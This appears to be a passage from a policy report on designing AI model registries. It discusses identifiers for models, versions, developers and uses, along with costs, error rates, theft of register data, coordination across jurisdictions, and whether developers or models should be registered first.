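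For model specs, the documents in which developers explain how a model should behave, they would let each developer decide where one model ends and the next begins, as long as an up-to-date spec covered everything it offered to the public. A company's entry in a register could similarly include the developer's own list of models. This would avoid many arguments about definitions, but officials would find it harder to compare one company's list with another's.

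McKernon and colleagues, who put the model at the centre, cite the FDA's identifiers as a precedent for following a product throughout its life.

### Cost, errors and theft

Officials have to check links as well as entries, and this costs money. The American aircraft register charges $5 for a three-year registration, which brings in about $500,000 a year from 300,000 aircraft. GAO has urged the FAA to raise its fees enough to pay for collecting and verifying owners' information. *Aircraft Registrations* (2024) reported that 12 of GAO's 15 recommendations were still open four years after GAO made them. A linked AI register with a similar budget would probably contain many unchecked links.

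Each additional link also adds a chance of error. An official tracing the bank's loan system to Alder follows three links, from the use to the version, from the version to its family, and from the family to the company. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 86 per cent. A wrong link can be worse than a missing one, because officials may spend days investigating the wrong company.

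Links between uses and versions will go out of date fastest. When Alder released its new version, 25 of the 40 registered uses switched to it. Alder can see which version each customer calls through its API, so its software could report the changes automatically. The operators could then confirm them at the half-yearly check that McKernon and colleagues propose for model entries. But if a company runs a downloaded model on its own computers, only that company knows when it has switched versions.

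The most serious objection is that the links would be useful to criminals. Someone who can bypass the safeguards of one model version could use a stolen register to find every bank and employer that relies on that version. Separate lists of models and uses would help them less.

A government could keep the links in a separate database and let officials search it for one incident at a time. It could also publish some identifiers and withhold others. The FDA publishes companies' registration numbers but gives out listing numbers only to a company's own contacts, according to its *How to download listing information*. These precautions would slow investigations, and they wouldn't stop an official with permission to search from stealing the data.

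Some of this burden depends on the level of risk at which the law requires registration. A lower threshold would add many entries and links, mostly for uses such as drafting letters.

### One model, several governments

A Chinese model sold in Europe and the United States could have a Chinese filing number, a record with the European Commission and, one day, an American registration number. If each government assigned its own number, officials who found a fault in a model couldn't easily tell whether the same model was in use in another country.

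American states could create this problem by themselves. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that two states with similar-looking thresholds may count training compute differently, so a model covered in one state may be exempt in the other. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all include incident reporting. The three states could therefore ask developers to put the same version number in those reports.

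The hash of a model's weights is the best starting point for a shared identifier, because governments would have to agree only on how to compute it, not on what counts as a model family. Each version's entry should list a hash for every format in which the developer stores that version. For a closed model, governments would have to rely on the developer to supply the hash or let inspectors compute it.

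Model families, companies and uses have no weights to hash, so somebody must issue identifying numbers for them. The FDA accredits private agencies to run the numbering systems for medical devices. According to the FDA's *Benefits of a UDI System*, one aim is a system that other countries recognise. AI regulators could accept numbers from the same few issuers. McKernon and colleagues also want national registers to follow international standards, partly so that developers don't have to prepare different paperwork for each country.

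Registries can use the same identifiers without sharing their files. Two governments could tell each other that version V-5041 had a fault without exchanging its test results. This arrangement would be easier to agree on than a common database, especially between rivals such as China and the United States.

### Which layer to build first

The pesticide and device systems both begin with the company. A pesticide maker must get a company number before it can register a factory, and a device maker registers its establishment before listing products. An advantage of this order for frontier AI is that officials would start with five to ten developers. They could then ask each one to list its models, and later require operators to register sensitive uses.

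New York has taken the first step and could take the second without a new law, because DIGIT can require more information on its form. DIGIT has reason to do so soon, because a company that files just before the 1 January 2027 deadline may not have to renew its statement until about the end of 2028. If the first form doesn't ask for a list of models, DIGIT might wait two years for one unless it asks separately.

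A legislature that begins by registering companies may stop there. Officials would then have the companies' addresses but no record of the models they were worried about. The rule for which companies must register would also limit any model registry added later. If a laboratory has too little revenue to register, its models won't be listed either.

A government that registers models first also learns the developers' names, because someone has to file each model's entry. It also creates the records needed to trace a deployment through its model to the developer. But before it can open the register, it has to set the thresholds, decide how to treat new versions and settle how to protect test results. Those decisions could take years, and officials would have no registry data until then.

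It is therefore easier to register developers first, provided the law sets a date for adding models. A government worried mainly about what the newest models can do has a stronger reason to start with a short entry for each model, listing little more than its name, a hash and the developer's contact details.

Under either plan, model versions need numbers before operators start registering uses. Otherwise the first operators to file will have no version number to enter and will have to amend their entries later. The EU still has time to avoid this. Developers already notify the Commission about the most advanced models, and the main duties for high-risk systems don't begin until 2 December 2027. If legislators add a field for the underlying model before then, providers can complete it when they first register instead of having to reopen their entries later.
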